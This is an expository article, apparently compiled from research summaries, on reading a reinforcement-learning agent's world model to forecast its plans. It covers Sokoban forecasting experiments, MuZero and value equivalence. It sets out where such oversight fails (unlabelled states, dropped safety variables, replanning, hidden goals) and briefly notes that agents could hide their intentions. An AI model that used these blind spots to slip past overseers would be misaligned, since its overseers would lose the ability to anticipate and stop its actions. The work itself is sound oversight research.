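# Reading an agent's learned world model to anticipate its plans before it acts

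## What it takes to read a plan from a world model

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what will follow from an action. Many robots and game-playing programs use one to compare possible futures before they act. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recounts an early form of the idea from 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that living things survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds, where they can try out an action before performing it.

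If an agent plans its next moves inside such a model, someone who can read the model might learn what the agent is about to do in time to stop it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides to run a red light to save time. The overseer, the person or system that tries to forecast the agent's actions and can stop it, would want to know before the car reaches the junction.

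Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* distinguishes the view that a world model is for understanding, so its internal parts should correspond to the objects and causes in a scene, from the view that it is for prediction, so uninterpretable parts are acceptable if it accurately predicts how the scene will change. An overseer needs both interpretable parts and accurate predictions. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) offer a workable minimum definition: the model predicts how things change in response to particular actions, it can run for many steps, and something uses its predictions to make decisions.

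### A robot, a box and a red square

Take a robot in a small room:

```
# # # # # #
# . X . # #
# . B T R #
# . . . # #
# # # # # #
```

The robot (R) starts in a doorway and can move up, down, left or right. When it moves into the box (B), it pushes the box one square if the square beyond is free. It cannot pull the box. Its task is to get the box onto the target (T). X is a red square where people tend to stand.

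These are the rules of Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) notes that a bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. In this level, if the robot moves left twice, it pushes the box against the left wall, where it can't get behind the box to push it back. The robot has to go round to the far side of the box instead. Exactly two routes solve the level in six moves, the minimum. The upper route is left, up, left, left, down, right, and it crosses the red square on the third move. The lower route is left, down, left, left, up, right, and it avoids that square.

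The *state* is the arrangement of the room at one moment, and the *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, designers also attach a number called a *reward* to each step. Here every move costs 1 and getting the box onto the target earns 10. *Value* is the total future reward the agent expects. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a starting state s₀ under a policy π as

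V_π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. A robot that plays perfectly can expect 10 − 6 = 4 at the start and 5 after its first move. Once it has shoved the box against the left wall, it has only costs ahead of it. Nothing in the reward depends on the red square, so the two routes are worth the same to the robot. Only the overseer minds which one it takes.

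The world model is a learned copy of the dynamics, which Murphy writes as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given state s and action a. Given the current room and the action "left", the model returns a predicted room, usually with a predicted reward. Repeatedly feeding the latest prediction back in with another action produces a *rollout*, one imagined run of the model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment.

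A *planner* is the procedure that searches a world model for good action sequences. The crudest one tries everything. With four possible moves and a depth of six that means 4,096 sequences, of which two put the box on the target, and each extra move of depth multiplies the count by four. So most planners search selectively. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible futures, one pass at a time. On each pass it starts from the present state and works down the tree, choosing at each state the action a with the highest score

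Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q is the average return that earlier passes found after that action. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action in that state, N(s) is the total for the state, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. When a pass reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update the averages back along the path. In the room, the branch that begins left, left soon gets low estimates and so few visits, while the upper and lower routes get many. The agent then typically takes the action with the most visits.

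### Where the plan is

Bush and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. They say an agent plans only if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Where an overseer should look for a plan depends on how the agent uses its world model.

Some agents search the model before every action, which Murphy calls decision-time planning. The robot in the doorway searches, makes the first move of the best sequence it found, looks at the room again and searches again. Its plan is the sequence the search favoured, together with the state the model predicts after each move. In MCTS, that sequence is the most-visited branch. An overseer can copy the plan from the computer's memory, but the robot is committed only to the first move.

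Other agents do their imagining beforehand. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the line by timing: in background planning, the agent uses the model to improve itself when it is not interacting with the real environment. Oh's main example is Dreamer, an agent that practises inside its own world model and learns a policy from the imagined results. Our robot might rehearse thousands of pushes this way and then simply react, square by square, once it is in the real room. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that such a policy may no longer query the model at all, though it can keep the biases it picked up in imagination. So there may be no plan to extract. An overseer who opens the world model finds a map of the room with no route on it. (The policy network might still form plans in its own activations,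 which is what Bush and colleagues look for in an agent that never had a world model.)

A third arrangement has become practical with coding agents, language models that write and run programs as they work. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, studies agents that keep their world model as a file. In the executable version, the agent writes its hypothesis about the environment as code and revises it as it learns. A dozen lines of Python would be enough for the room, but they would describe its rules without including a route. The plan is the sequence of moves that the agent derives from the file and intends to carry out. It might be the output of a search program that the agent runs on the rules, or a line in its notes. Agents vary in how closely they follow the file. The system in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the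 Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which plays puzzle games with unexplained rules, uses its model to plan before acting. One of Rodionov's agents has a plan-executing tool in its workspace, but none of its instructions mention the tool.

### Four conditions

To forecast an agent by reading its world model, an overseer needs four things to be true:

1. The parts of the model's state have known meaning.
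2. The model's predictions are right in the situation at hand.
3. The overseer can extract the plan the agent actually chose, and not merely the options it considered.
4. The agent then follows that plan.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose the robot's model represents the room as 32 unlabelled numbers and predicts well, the overseer can copy out the chosen branch, and the robot will stick to it. The overseer gets six moves and six lists of numbers. In a room this small they could trace the moves on a floor plan, but they would then be relying on the floor plan instead of the model's numbers, and nobody has a good enough map to do the same for a city street. Labelling the numbers won't help either if the state leaves out the thing the overseer cares about. Wang and colleagues observe that two histories can look the same for predicting reward and still differ in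 a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. The robot's model could drop such a variable, like the colour of the floor, and the robot would score just as well. The risk grows when the model learns to predict little beyond what earns reward, as in the game-playing agent MuZero.

Even if every part of the state has a clear label, the model's prediction can fail if someone waxes the floor overnight. The overseer reads that the robot will take the lower route and leave the box on the target. The robot makes exactly those six moves, but on the last one the box slides over the target and into the doorway, where it blocks the way out. The model's record on past moves was perfect because they all happened on a dry floor. Rodionov likewise notes that when a written model is tested by replaying recorded moves through it, a match shows that the model fits what the agent has already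 observed, but not whether it is right about states the agent has never seen.

Planning makes this worse, because a planner selects actions with high predicted reward, and some of the model's errors make that prediction too high. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the robot's model is correct except that it lets the robot drag the box backwards. In that model, moving left and then right puts the box on the target for a score of 8, so a thorough planner will choose those two moves over the best plan that would really work, which scores 4. The robot will then step out of the doorway and back while the box stays where it is. The model could still look nearly perfect when its accuracy is averaged over recorded moves, even though the plan depends on its one error.

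The third condition is that the overseer can tell which rollout the planner chose. Suppose the floor is dry again, the labels are clear and the robot keeps to its decisions, but the overseer has only an unmarked log of every rollout the planner tried. Some rollouts cross the red square, some pass below it, and a few ram the box into the wall. These rollouts aren't evidence of what the robot will do, since a careful planner examines bad options in order to reject them. An overseer who raised the alarm at each one would constantly be switching the robot off. With MCTS, the visit counts usually show which action the planner will choose. Thinker, an agent that learns for itself how to use its world model, has no visit counts, and Chung and colleagues say that it is generally unknown which action Thinker will select at the end of its deliberation.

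In the last case, the overseer reads the right plan, correctly labelled and correctly predicted, and that plan is to take the lower route. The robot moves left, then searches again from its new square. Up and down are each worth 5 there, and this time the search happens to visit up more often. Chung and colleagues warn of this in MuZero, which also repeats its search at every step and may change its plan. The overseer's forecast accurately reported a decision that the robot then dropped. The overseer can read the plan again after each move, and here would still have two moves in which to act, but can no longer anticipate the robot's route as far ahead.

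Agents can also have good reasons to abandon a plan. The tool in Rodionov's workspace carries out a plan one move at a time, compares each result with the prediction, and cancels the remaining moves at the first mismatch. This is sensible when the model turns out to be wrong, but from then on the overseer can't rely on the plan they read beforehand.

### Actions, events and simulation

"The robot turns left" and "the robot enters the red square" are different sorts of forecast. Chung and colleagues define an action forecast as an estimate of

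P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, …, A_{t+L} | S_t, A_t),

the probability of each possible sequence of the next L actions, given the present state and action. For an event forecast, the overseer picks a yes-or-no test, such as whether the robot is standing on the red square, and estimates the probability that the answer is yes at least once within L steps.

An overseer can forecast an agent's actions correctly without forecasting the outcome correctly, or the reverse. If the robot is equally likely to take the upper or lower route, nobody has better than even odds of forecasting its next five actions correctly. But both routes bring it to the square on the left of the box on the fifth move, so that event is certain. On the waxed floor, the overseer had every action right but the outcome wrong. Overseers mostly care about outcomes, so the first two conditions matter a lot to them. When states are unlabelled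 or predictions are bad, an overseer can still forecast the moves correctly but fail to forecast where they lead.

Someone who can't see inside the agent has to extrapolate from what it has done so far. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) treats predictability as a person's ability to say how a behaviour will end after seeing it begin. In the room, a bystander gets only one move of warning before the robot reaches the red square, because both routes start with the same move and look identical until the robot turns upwards. If the four conditions hold, an overseer who reads the upper route off the robot's search at the start gets three moves of warning.

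An overseer can also look ahead without a plan to read, by running a copy of the agent's policy in a world model and watching what it does. This simulates the agent rather than reading it, and it works even for a robot that imagined outcomes only during training and now just reacts. The world model need not be the agent's own. Wang and colleagues argue that a model used to evaluate an agent is better evidence when it is sufficiently independent of that agent. But the model must produce the same kind of input that the agent normally receives, which Chung and colleagues note is hard when that input is a car's camera feed.

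Simulation depends more on accurate prediction, because errors feed back into behaviour. If the model misplaces the box after the first move, the policy responds to the wrong position and may choose a second move it would never make in the real room. Agents that search are also harder to simulate, because the simulated agent has to plan at every step. To forecast five moves of a robot that looks five moves ahead, the model must stay reliable for ten. Chung and colleagues measured whether reading or simulation gives better forecasts in practice, using Sokoban and four kinds of agent.

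## Forecasting four Sokoban agents from their plans

In October 2024, Chung and colleagues published what is still the most direct test of whether reading an agent's plan helps forecast its behaviour. They trained four agents to play Sokoban, recorded part of each agent's internal computation as it chose its moves, and measured how much that record improved a forecaster's predictions.

### The game and the four agents

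The full game works like the robot's small room, but with four boxes and four targets. The agent must get every box onto a target, and a second box blocks a push just as a wall does. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), every episode uses a newly generated level on a ten-by-ten grid, so an agent can't memorise solutions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites a 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

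Chung and colleagues chose the game partly because a level can have several solutions, like the two routes in the robot's room.

Two of the four agents plan with a world model. One of them, MuZero, runs Monte Carlo tree search before every move, here with 100 imagined steps per search. The forecaster received the most-visited rollout, including the predicted board after each move.

The other planner, *Thinker*, comes from Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023). It has no fixed search procedure and learns by trial and error how to use its world model. Before each real move, it tries 19 imagined ones in the model. At each of these, it also decides whether to jump back to the present position and start a new rollout, which it must do once it is five moves deep. Throughout, it receives a running record of how often it has tried each possible first move and the average and best returns that followed.

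The *Thinker* paper shows a position where the agent imagined four rollouts, pushing different boxes towards targets, and then followed the third for its next five real moves, probably because the predicted return was high. All four were reasonable plans. Nobody can generally tell in advance which rollout Thinker will follow, so Chung and colleagues gave the forecaster all of them, along with the running totals.

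DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) has no world model. Its network repeats its internal computation several times before each move and plays better with more repetitions, which led its designers to argue that it plans internally. The forecaster received DRC's hidden activations after each repetition.

The fourth agent is a plain network trained with IMPALA, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It takes in a picture of the board and outputs a move, with no world model and no search. In *Thinker*, an agent trained with the same algorithm solved 94.5% of levels when it could take imagined steps and 56.7% when it couldn't. Chung and colleagues used IMPALA as their example of an agent that doesn't plan, and gave the forecaster the activations of the last layer that processes the picture.

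They expected the explicit plans to be the most useful, because people can usually interpret them, followed by DRC's activations and then IMPALA's.

### The forecaster and its two tests

Chung and colleagues used another neural network, the forecaster, as the overseer. They trained each agent on 25 million moves, froze it, and recorded it playing. They then trained a forecaster on between 1,000 and 50,000 recorded steps and tested it on 10,000 others, from levels that were not in its training data. Every forecaster received the current board and the agent's current move. All but the baseline also received the agent's internal record.

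In the first test, the forecaster had to predict the agent's next five actions and got credit only if all five were right. There are more than a thousand possible sequences of five moves.

For the second test, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue. The colour had no effect on the game, and the forecaster had to predict whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps. They scored these forecasts with the F1 score,

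F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of "yes" forecasts that came true and R is the share of actual visits that the forecaster caught. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. An agent won't reach most squares within five steps, so a forecaster that always answered "no" could be right most of the time without catching a single visit. Its F1 score would be zero.

### What the plans added

After 50,000 training steps, the forecaster predicted MuZero's next five actions correctly 40% of the time from the board and current move alone. Adding the plan raised this to 87%. The gain for Thinker was similar. Chung and colleagues attribute these gains to the fact that both agents tend to follow their plans, MuZero because of its design and Thinker because it has learned to.

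The per-move accuracy behind these scores is higher. If errors on the five moves were independent, a per-move accuracy of p would give a score of p⁵, so

0.40^(1/5) ≈ 0.83 and 0.87^(1/5) ≈ 0.97.

On that assumption, the plan cuts the error rate from about one move in six to about one in 36. But the errors probably aren't independent. If the forecaster expects the agent to go round the right side of a box and it goes left, the forecaster is likely to get the next few moves wrong too. If every failed forecast got all five moves wrong, per-move accuracy would be the same as the score, 40% without the plan and 87% with it. If every failed forecast got only one move wrong, per-move accuracy would be 88% without the plan and 97% with it.

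By the same rough arithmetic, at 97% accuracy per move, a ten-move forecast would be entirely right about 76% of the time and a 20-move forecast about 57%. The real figures might well be lower, since the world model learned from stretches of about five moves and would have to predict further ahead than that.

The 87% is the score of a network trained on up to 50,000 examples of this particular MuZero agent's plans and what the agent did next. Such a network can learn which plans the agent is unlikely to follow, so the score also doesn't measure how often MuZero did what its plan listed. The remaining 13% includes both plans that MuZero dropped when it searched again and mistakes by the forecaster.

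For DRC and IMPALA the gain in forecasting actions was moderate, though Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's "minimal" in their slides. They suggest that the gain might come from a plan in the activations, or just from the activations being a more convenient summary of the board than the raw picture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but Bush and colleagues later found that DRC does form plans in its activations.

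Access to MuZero's and Thinker's plans again helped a lot with forecasts about the blue square, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all. Chung and colleagues think these two agents learn to leave the blue square out of their internal representation because it has no effect on reward. A follow-up test on IMPALA supports this explanation. Event forecasts improved slightly when the forecaster received activations from all three blocks of the network instead of only the last, probably because the earlier blocks still encoded the blue square.

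This explanation seems incomplete, though. The forecaster always received a picture of the current board, which showed the blue square, so it needed the agent's activations only to work out where the agent was going. DRC's activations evidently hold some information about that, since they improved the action forecasts. The forecaster may have had trouble combining this information with the square's location. MuZero's rollout contains a predicted picture of the board after every move, so the forecaster can check each picture for the character on the blue square. With DRC, it would have to turn unlabelled activations into a route and then check whether the route crosses the square.

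### Simulating the agent instead

Chung and colleagues also tried forecasting DRC and IMPALA by simulation. They trained a world model alongside each agent, which the agent never used. Then they ran the agent's policy inside the model for five steps and gave the forecaster the resulting rollout. In their slides, they compare reading an agent to observing an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in a controlled, Matrix-like environment and watching what it does.

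Simulating DRC and IMPALA in a world model gave better forecasts of both actions and events than using the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one. A perfect model would have reproduced the agents' behavior exactly, because they always took their most probable action and the game had no randomness.

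So the agents forecast most accurately in the experiment were the ones whose internals were least useful to read. But this compared different agents, and Chung and colleagues did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, because simulating a planner requires a model that stays reliable for longer. An overseer of a planning agent therefore can't use these results to choose a method.

These conditions were ideal for simulation, so Chung and colleagues repeated the tests in three settings where the world model was bound to be worse. To show how each model fails, they had it predict the result of five "up" moves in a row.

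- In the first setting they shrank the model, cutting its internal channels from 128 to 32. It predicted that the agent could push a box through a wall, and the blue square disappeared from its pictures.
- In the second, the game ignored the agent's move a quarter of the time. The model was deterministic and couldn't represent this, so the character gradually faded from its predicted pictures. The chance that five moves in a row all take effect is only about 24%, so most five-step simulations would go wrong somewhere.
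- In the third, the game displayed the character up to one step away from its true position. The character vanished from the model's predictions altogether.

Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they came from MuZero's and Thinker's plans than from simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can work with a poor model. Tree search needs good estimates of reward and value, but the predicted board can be wrong without changing which move looks best. A simulated policy doesn't tolerate such errors, because it reacts to every faded character or box inside a wall.

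Event forecasts showed no consistent winner. In effect, the second of the four conditions (correct predictions) was not met, while the third and fourth more or less were.

This evidence is weaker than the main result. For these tests, Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each type per setting, while the main result rests on three separately trained agents of each type with three forecasters each. They also compare how far each score fell, and simulation's scores could drop further because they started higher. In the third setting, all four agents played badly anyway because they couldn't be sure where they were.

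### A model trained to be readable

In this experiment, Chung and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual world model with the one from *Thinker*. The usual model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the board. The *Thinker* model has two linked networks. One predicts the next picture of the board, the reward and whether the level ends. The other takes in those pictures and estimates value and likely moves.

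In *Thinker*, the first network mainly had to predict accurately the features of the picture that the second network used. For the forecasting experiment, Chung and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the predicted picture and the real one, so that the model would keep features that don't affect reward, such as the blue square.

MuZero therefore met the first condition because the researchers had trained it to be readable. This also makes it harder to compare the kinds of agent, because the two planners' models were trained to preserve the blue square, while nothing in the training of DRC or IMPALA encouraged their networks to keep it. The event test results may reflect that extra penalty as much as planning. A DRC trained to reproduce the board from its activations might have done better.

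It is unclear how much of the jump from 40% to 87% depends on the substitution. An overseer could also copy the moves of the most-visited branch from a standard MuZero, but would have no pictures of where they lead, so the event forecasts would probably lose the most accuracy.

On the other hand, the extra penalty used to make the model readable did not hurt the agents' performance, and MuZero played better with this model than it had with its usual one in *Thinker*. The researchers also gave the model no information about which event they would ask about. It learned to predict the whole board, including the blue square.

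That might not hold elsewhere. In *Thinker*, Chung and colleagues warn that a penalty on every pixel can use up a model's capacity on inessential details. They think it suits Sokoban, where each part of the picture matters about equally, but may not suit a game like Breakout. The shrunken model in the first of the three degraded settings was trained with the same penalty and still lost the blue square, which shows what can happen when capacity runs short.

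The experiment has other limits. It covers one game and a horizon of five steps. The agents used greedy policies, meaning that they always took the action they rated most probable, and an agent that sometimes picks at random would be harder to forecast. They were also frozen, so the forecasters never had to keep up with an agent that was still learning. And since the blue square meant nothing to the agents, they had no reason to seek it out or to hide that they were heading for it. (Chung and colleagues also warn that a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that was doing nothing wrong.)

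### Later tests on language-model agents

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Sokoban comparison. The closest later work is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which was given a maze as text and moved towards a goal one step at a time. Like DRC, it had no separate world model to inspect.

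A small network was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves from its internal activations. The network predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't use its earlier guesses to work out later moves, in effect doing the planning itself. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the agent had written out its reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, using activations recorded before the agent began to reason, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

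The gap between 7.3% and the 87% for MuZero is partly due to the set-up. Arghal and colleagues' decoder saw only activations, while Chung and colleagues' forecasters also saw the board, which by itself was enough for 40%. The activations clearly held some information about later moves, but not nearly enough to forecast a route. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode, but less could be decoded about moves further ahead, so an overseer who waited for the agent to finish thinking would get a better forecast that covered fewer moves.

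Making a language model commit to an action early gives better forecasts, at least for coarse questions. *SPORK* (2026) speeds up agents that call outside tools, such as a search engine. When the model Qwen3-32B starts to reason, the method forces a copy of it to write a tool call immediately, then compares that call with the one the model eventually makes. On GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, the early guess named the right tool 98.3% of the time but got every detail of the call right only 7.6% of the time. Accuracy on the full call rose to 61% when the model was four-fifths of the way through its reasoning, and to 97.5% at the end. An overseer might therefore know very early that an agent is about to run a search, but not learn what it will search for until late.

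A record can be very informative about future behaviour to a trained forecaster without being informative to someone who simply reads it. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters on the written reasoning of two small language models. From one piece of reasoning, a forecaster had to predict how likely the model was to repeat its answer on another run, or which parts of the question the answer depended on. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same reasoning as ordinary text. In the Sokoban experiment, a person could at least look at MuZero's predicted boards, but a better forecast from DRC's activations would not have shown anyone what the plan was.

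### What behaviour alone can rule out

The forecaster that set the 40% baseline had no access to the agents' internals and was tested on levels like those it had trained on. Overseers tend to worry more about situations unlike any the agent has faced. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out mathematically how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in such situations.

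The assumptions favour the observer. The agent acts as if it has a causal model of its surroundings, a set of variables and rules for how each depends on the others. It always picks the decision with the highest expected payoff under that model. The model is "grounded", meaning that it exactly predicts the effects of every possible decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting payoffs, in data varied enough to include every decision.

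Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Of these, half do well on A and all do well on B. Hospitals now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

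The training data cover only the 40% who were at that level already. Nobody has seen what happens when a drug brings the other 60% to that level, so the AI's model could predict anything for them. The AI might expect B to succeed for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, and Bellot and colleagues write out two complete causal models that fit the training data equally well. An AI with the first would choose B and an AI with the second would choose A, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

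Their first theorem says exactly when the observer can. In a simple case like this one, where the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out A if and only if

q·p_B > q·p_A + (1 − q).

Here q is the share of training patients who already had that blood pressure, and p_A and p_B are the success rates of the two treatments among them. The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from B, and the right side is the highest it could expect from A. If A works 50% of the time and B works 100% of the time, q has to exceed two-thirds. Even if A always failed and B always worked, q would have to exceed one-half, so the observer can rule out a treatment only if most training patients already had the "new" blood pressure.

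Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges, and so does knowing something about how the variables influence each other. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules anything out.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the ranges again. In the original example, the AI's expected success rate for B could be at most 40 percentage points below its rate for A. If its model of the training environment can be slightly wrong, the maximum gap grows to 55 points. A hidden goal is a bigger problem. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the one the doctors measure. The observer can still calculate some limits if the two usually agree, but can't calculate any if they know nothing about how the two are related.

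Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in familiar surroundings. Bellot and colleagues show that no amount of behaviour can reveal whether an AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Observers can, however, use behaviour to narrow down how much harm the AI expects its decisions to cause.

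These results apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. An overseer who could run the medical AI's own causal model would hold blood pressure fixed in the model and test both treatments there. In the first of Bellot and colleagues' two models, treatment A succeeds for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the second, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. In either case, the overseer would know which treatment the AI was going to choose, even if the model was wrong about the patients.

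## MuZero: a world model that predicts value

DeepMind trained MuZero's world model to predict only what its planner needs. The model has no named variables, unlike the causal model of Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, which has variables such as blood pressure that an overseer would understand. Chung and colleagues got readable plans from MuZero by replacing its world model with one they had trained to reproduce the board.

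MuZero first appeared in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead with a simulator that contained the rules of the game. MuZero had to learn a substitute from experience, and it still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best agent in 42 of them.

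### How MuZero picks a move

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

- The *representation* network h turns recent observations into a *latent state*, a vector of learned numbers that stands for a situation and has no labels of its own: s₀ = h(o₁, …, o_t). In Go it takes in the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
- The *dynamics* network g takes a latent state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k).
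- The *prediction* network f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value: (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k). The policy is a quick guess at which actions a full search would favour, often called the *policy prior*.

After h encodes the current situation, MuZero doesn't use another observation until it has made a real move. Until then, it simulates the future as a chain of latent states.

The planner is Monte Carlo tree search with a scoring formula that makes use of the policy prior. At each state in the tree, it follows the action with the highest

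Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · [√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))] · [1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)].

Q and N are the average return and the visit counts, as before, with Q rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the policy prior. The last bracket rises only slightly during a search, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

The prior strongly influences which actions the search tries. An untried action starts with a Q of zero, so after 800 visits to a state, it would score about 18 if its prior were 50% and about 0.36 if its prior were 1%. If another action has had a Q of 0.8 throughout, the search will never have tried the action with the 1% prior.

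When a pass reaches a new state, MuZero calls g and f once each and updates the averages with the predicted rewards plus the value of the new state. Suppose that in the robot's room a pass follows the upper route for five moves and reaches the square to the left of the box. Those moves cost 5 in total, and the new state is worth 9 (one more move, then the reward of 10). The pass therefore adds a return of −5 + 9 = 4 to the average for the first move. (MuZero can also shrink each reward by a *discount factor* γ for every step of delay. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 0.997 in Atari and no discount in board games.)

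MuZero runs 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then samples an action with probabilities based on the visit counts. During training on Atari, the sampling gradually became less random. If one action has 60% of the visits and the only alternative has 40%, the first has a 60% chance of being chosen early in training and about 84% at the end. So an overseer who reads the tree of an agent that is still learning can't be sure of even its next move.

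### What the loss leaves out

To train the three networks, MuZero takes a recorded position, runs the model forward for five steps using the actions it really took, and compares its predictions with the record. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

Σ_{k=0}^{5} [ℓʳ(u_{t+k}, r_k) + ℓᵛ(z_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓᵖ(π_{t+k}, p_k)] + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z. In board games, z is the final result, and in Atari it is the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The third compares the policy prior with π, the share of visits that each action received when MuZero searched from that later position. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

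Training shapes the latent states only through the rewards, values and policies that the networks compute from them. The loss has no term that trains s₃ to match the encoding of the real position three moves later, or to contain enough information to reconstruct that position.

Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately did not train MuZero's model to reconstruct observations. Earlier models that reconstructed every pixel used most of their capacity on detail that might not matter, and agents that planned with them did poorly on Atari. MuZero can invent "the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a model a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it predicts value correctly even where it mispredicts what the agent will observe.

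### The vase

The theory behind this design is called *value equivalence*. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define a model as proper value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every policy π in Π and every state s,

where ṽ_π is the value of π according to the model and v_π is its value in the real environment. The model must be right about how much reward each policy will earn, but it can be wrong about anything else.

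Suppose someone puts a vase on the red square in the robot's room. The upper route breaks it and the lower route doesn't, and the reward is the same as before. After five moves, both routes bring the robot to the left of the box, with the box in the same place:

| | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and box after five moves | robot left of box | robot left of box |
| Vase | broken | intact |
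| Reward so far | −5 | −5 |
| Best next move | right | right |
| Value of the state | 9 | 9 |

The two states differ only in the vase, and every quantity in MuZero's loss is the same for both, so the networks can give them the same latent state without increasing the loss. The robot then plans perfectly, since both routes are worth 4, but it might break the vase half the time. The overseer couldn't use a decoder or probe to find out whether a given plan breaks the vase, because both states would have the same vector. They would have to trace the planned moves on their own floor plan.

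Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x, then a value-equivalent model can treat y in any way. In the room, x is the position of the robot and the box, y is the condition of the vase, and Π is any set of policies that ignore the vase.

The networks don't have to merge the two states, and traces of the vase might survive by accident, as traces of the blue square apparently did in the earlier layers of the IMPALA agent. But "in any way at all" also allows a model that has a clearly labelled vase and predicts that it never breaks, which is worse than a model with no vase. The overseer would read "intact" at the end of the upper route, and training would never correct the error.

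The model can even be wrong about how the agent moves. For a small grid world called Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues picked a random model that had the right value for every policy. They ran the best policy in both the model and the real grid. In the model, the agent repeatedly moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. The errors balanced out, so the values were still correct.

When events are random, the model can also predict value correctly while misrepresenting the world. Suppose a push has an even chance of leading to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. MuZero's dynamics network always predicts a single next state, and a state worth 5 would satisfy the value term of the loss, although no such outcome can happen. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that a model with a single prediction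 can be good enough for one-step decisions even when the environment is random. They also show that sampling different outcomes doesn't solve the problem by itself. With a model that does this, a loss like MuZero's equals the squared error in average value plus the variance of the predicted values, so training favours models that understate how much outcomes vary. They propose subtracting an estimate of that variance from the loss.

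Value equivalence is still a reasonable basis for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is value equivalent for all deterministic policies, then the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the real environment. But they show that MuZero's loss pushes the model towards value equivalence only for the policy MuZero is following at the time. If the best policy is a different one, the model may predict its value incorrectly, and the guarantee no longer applies.

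### How accurate the values are

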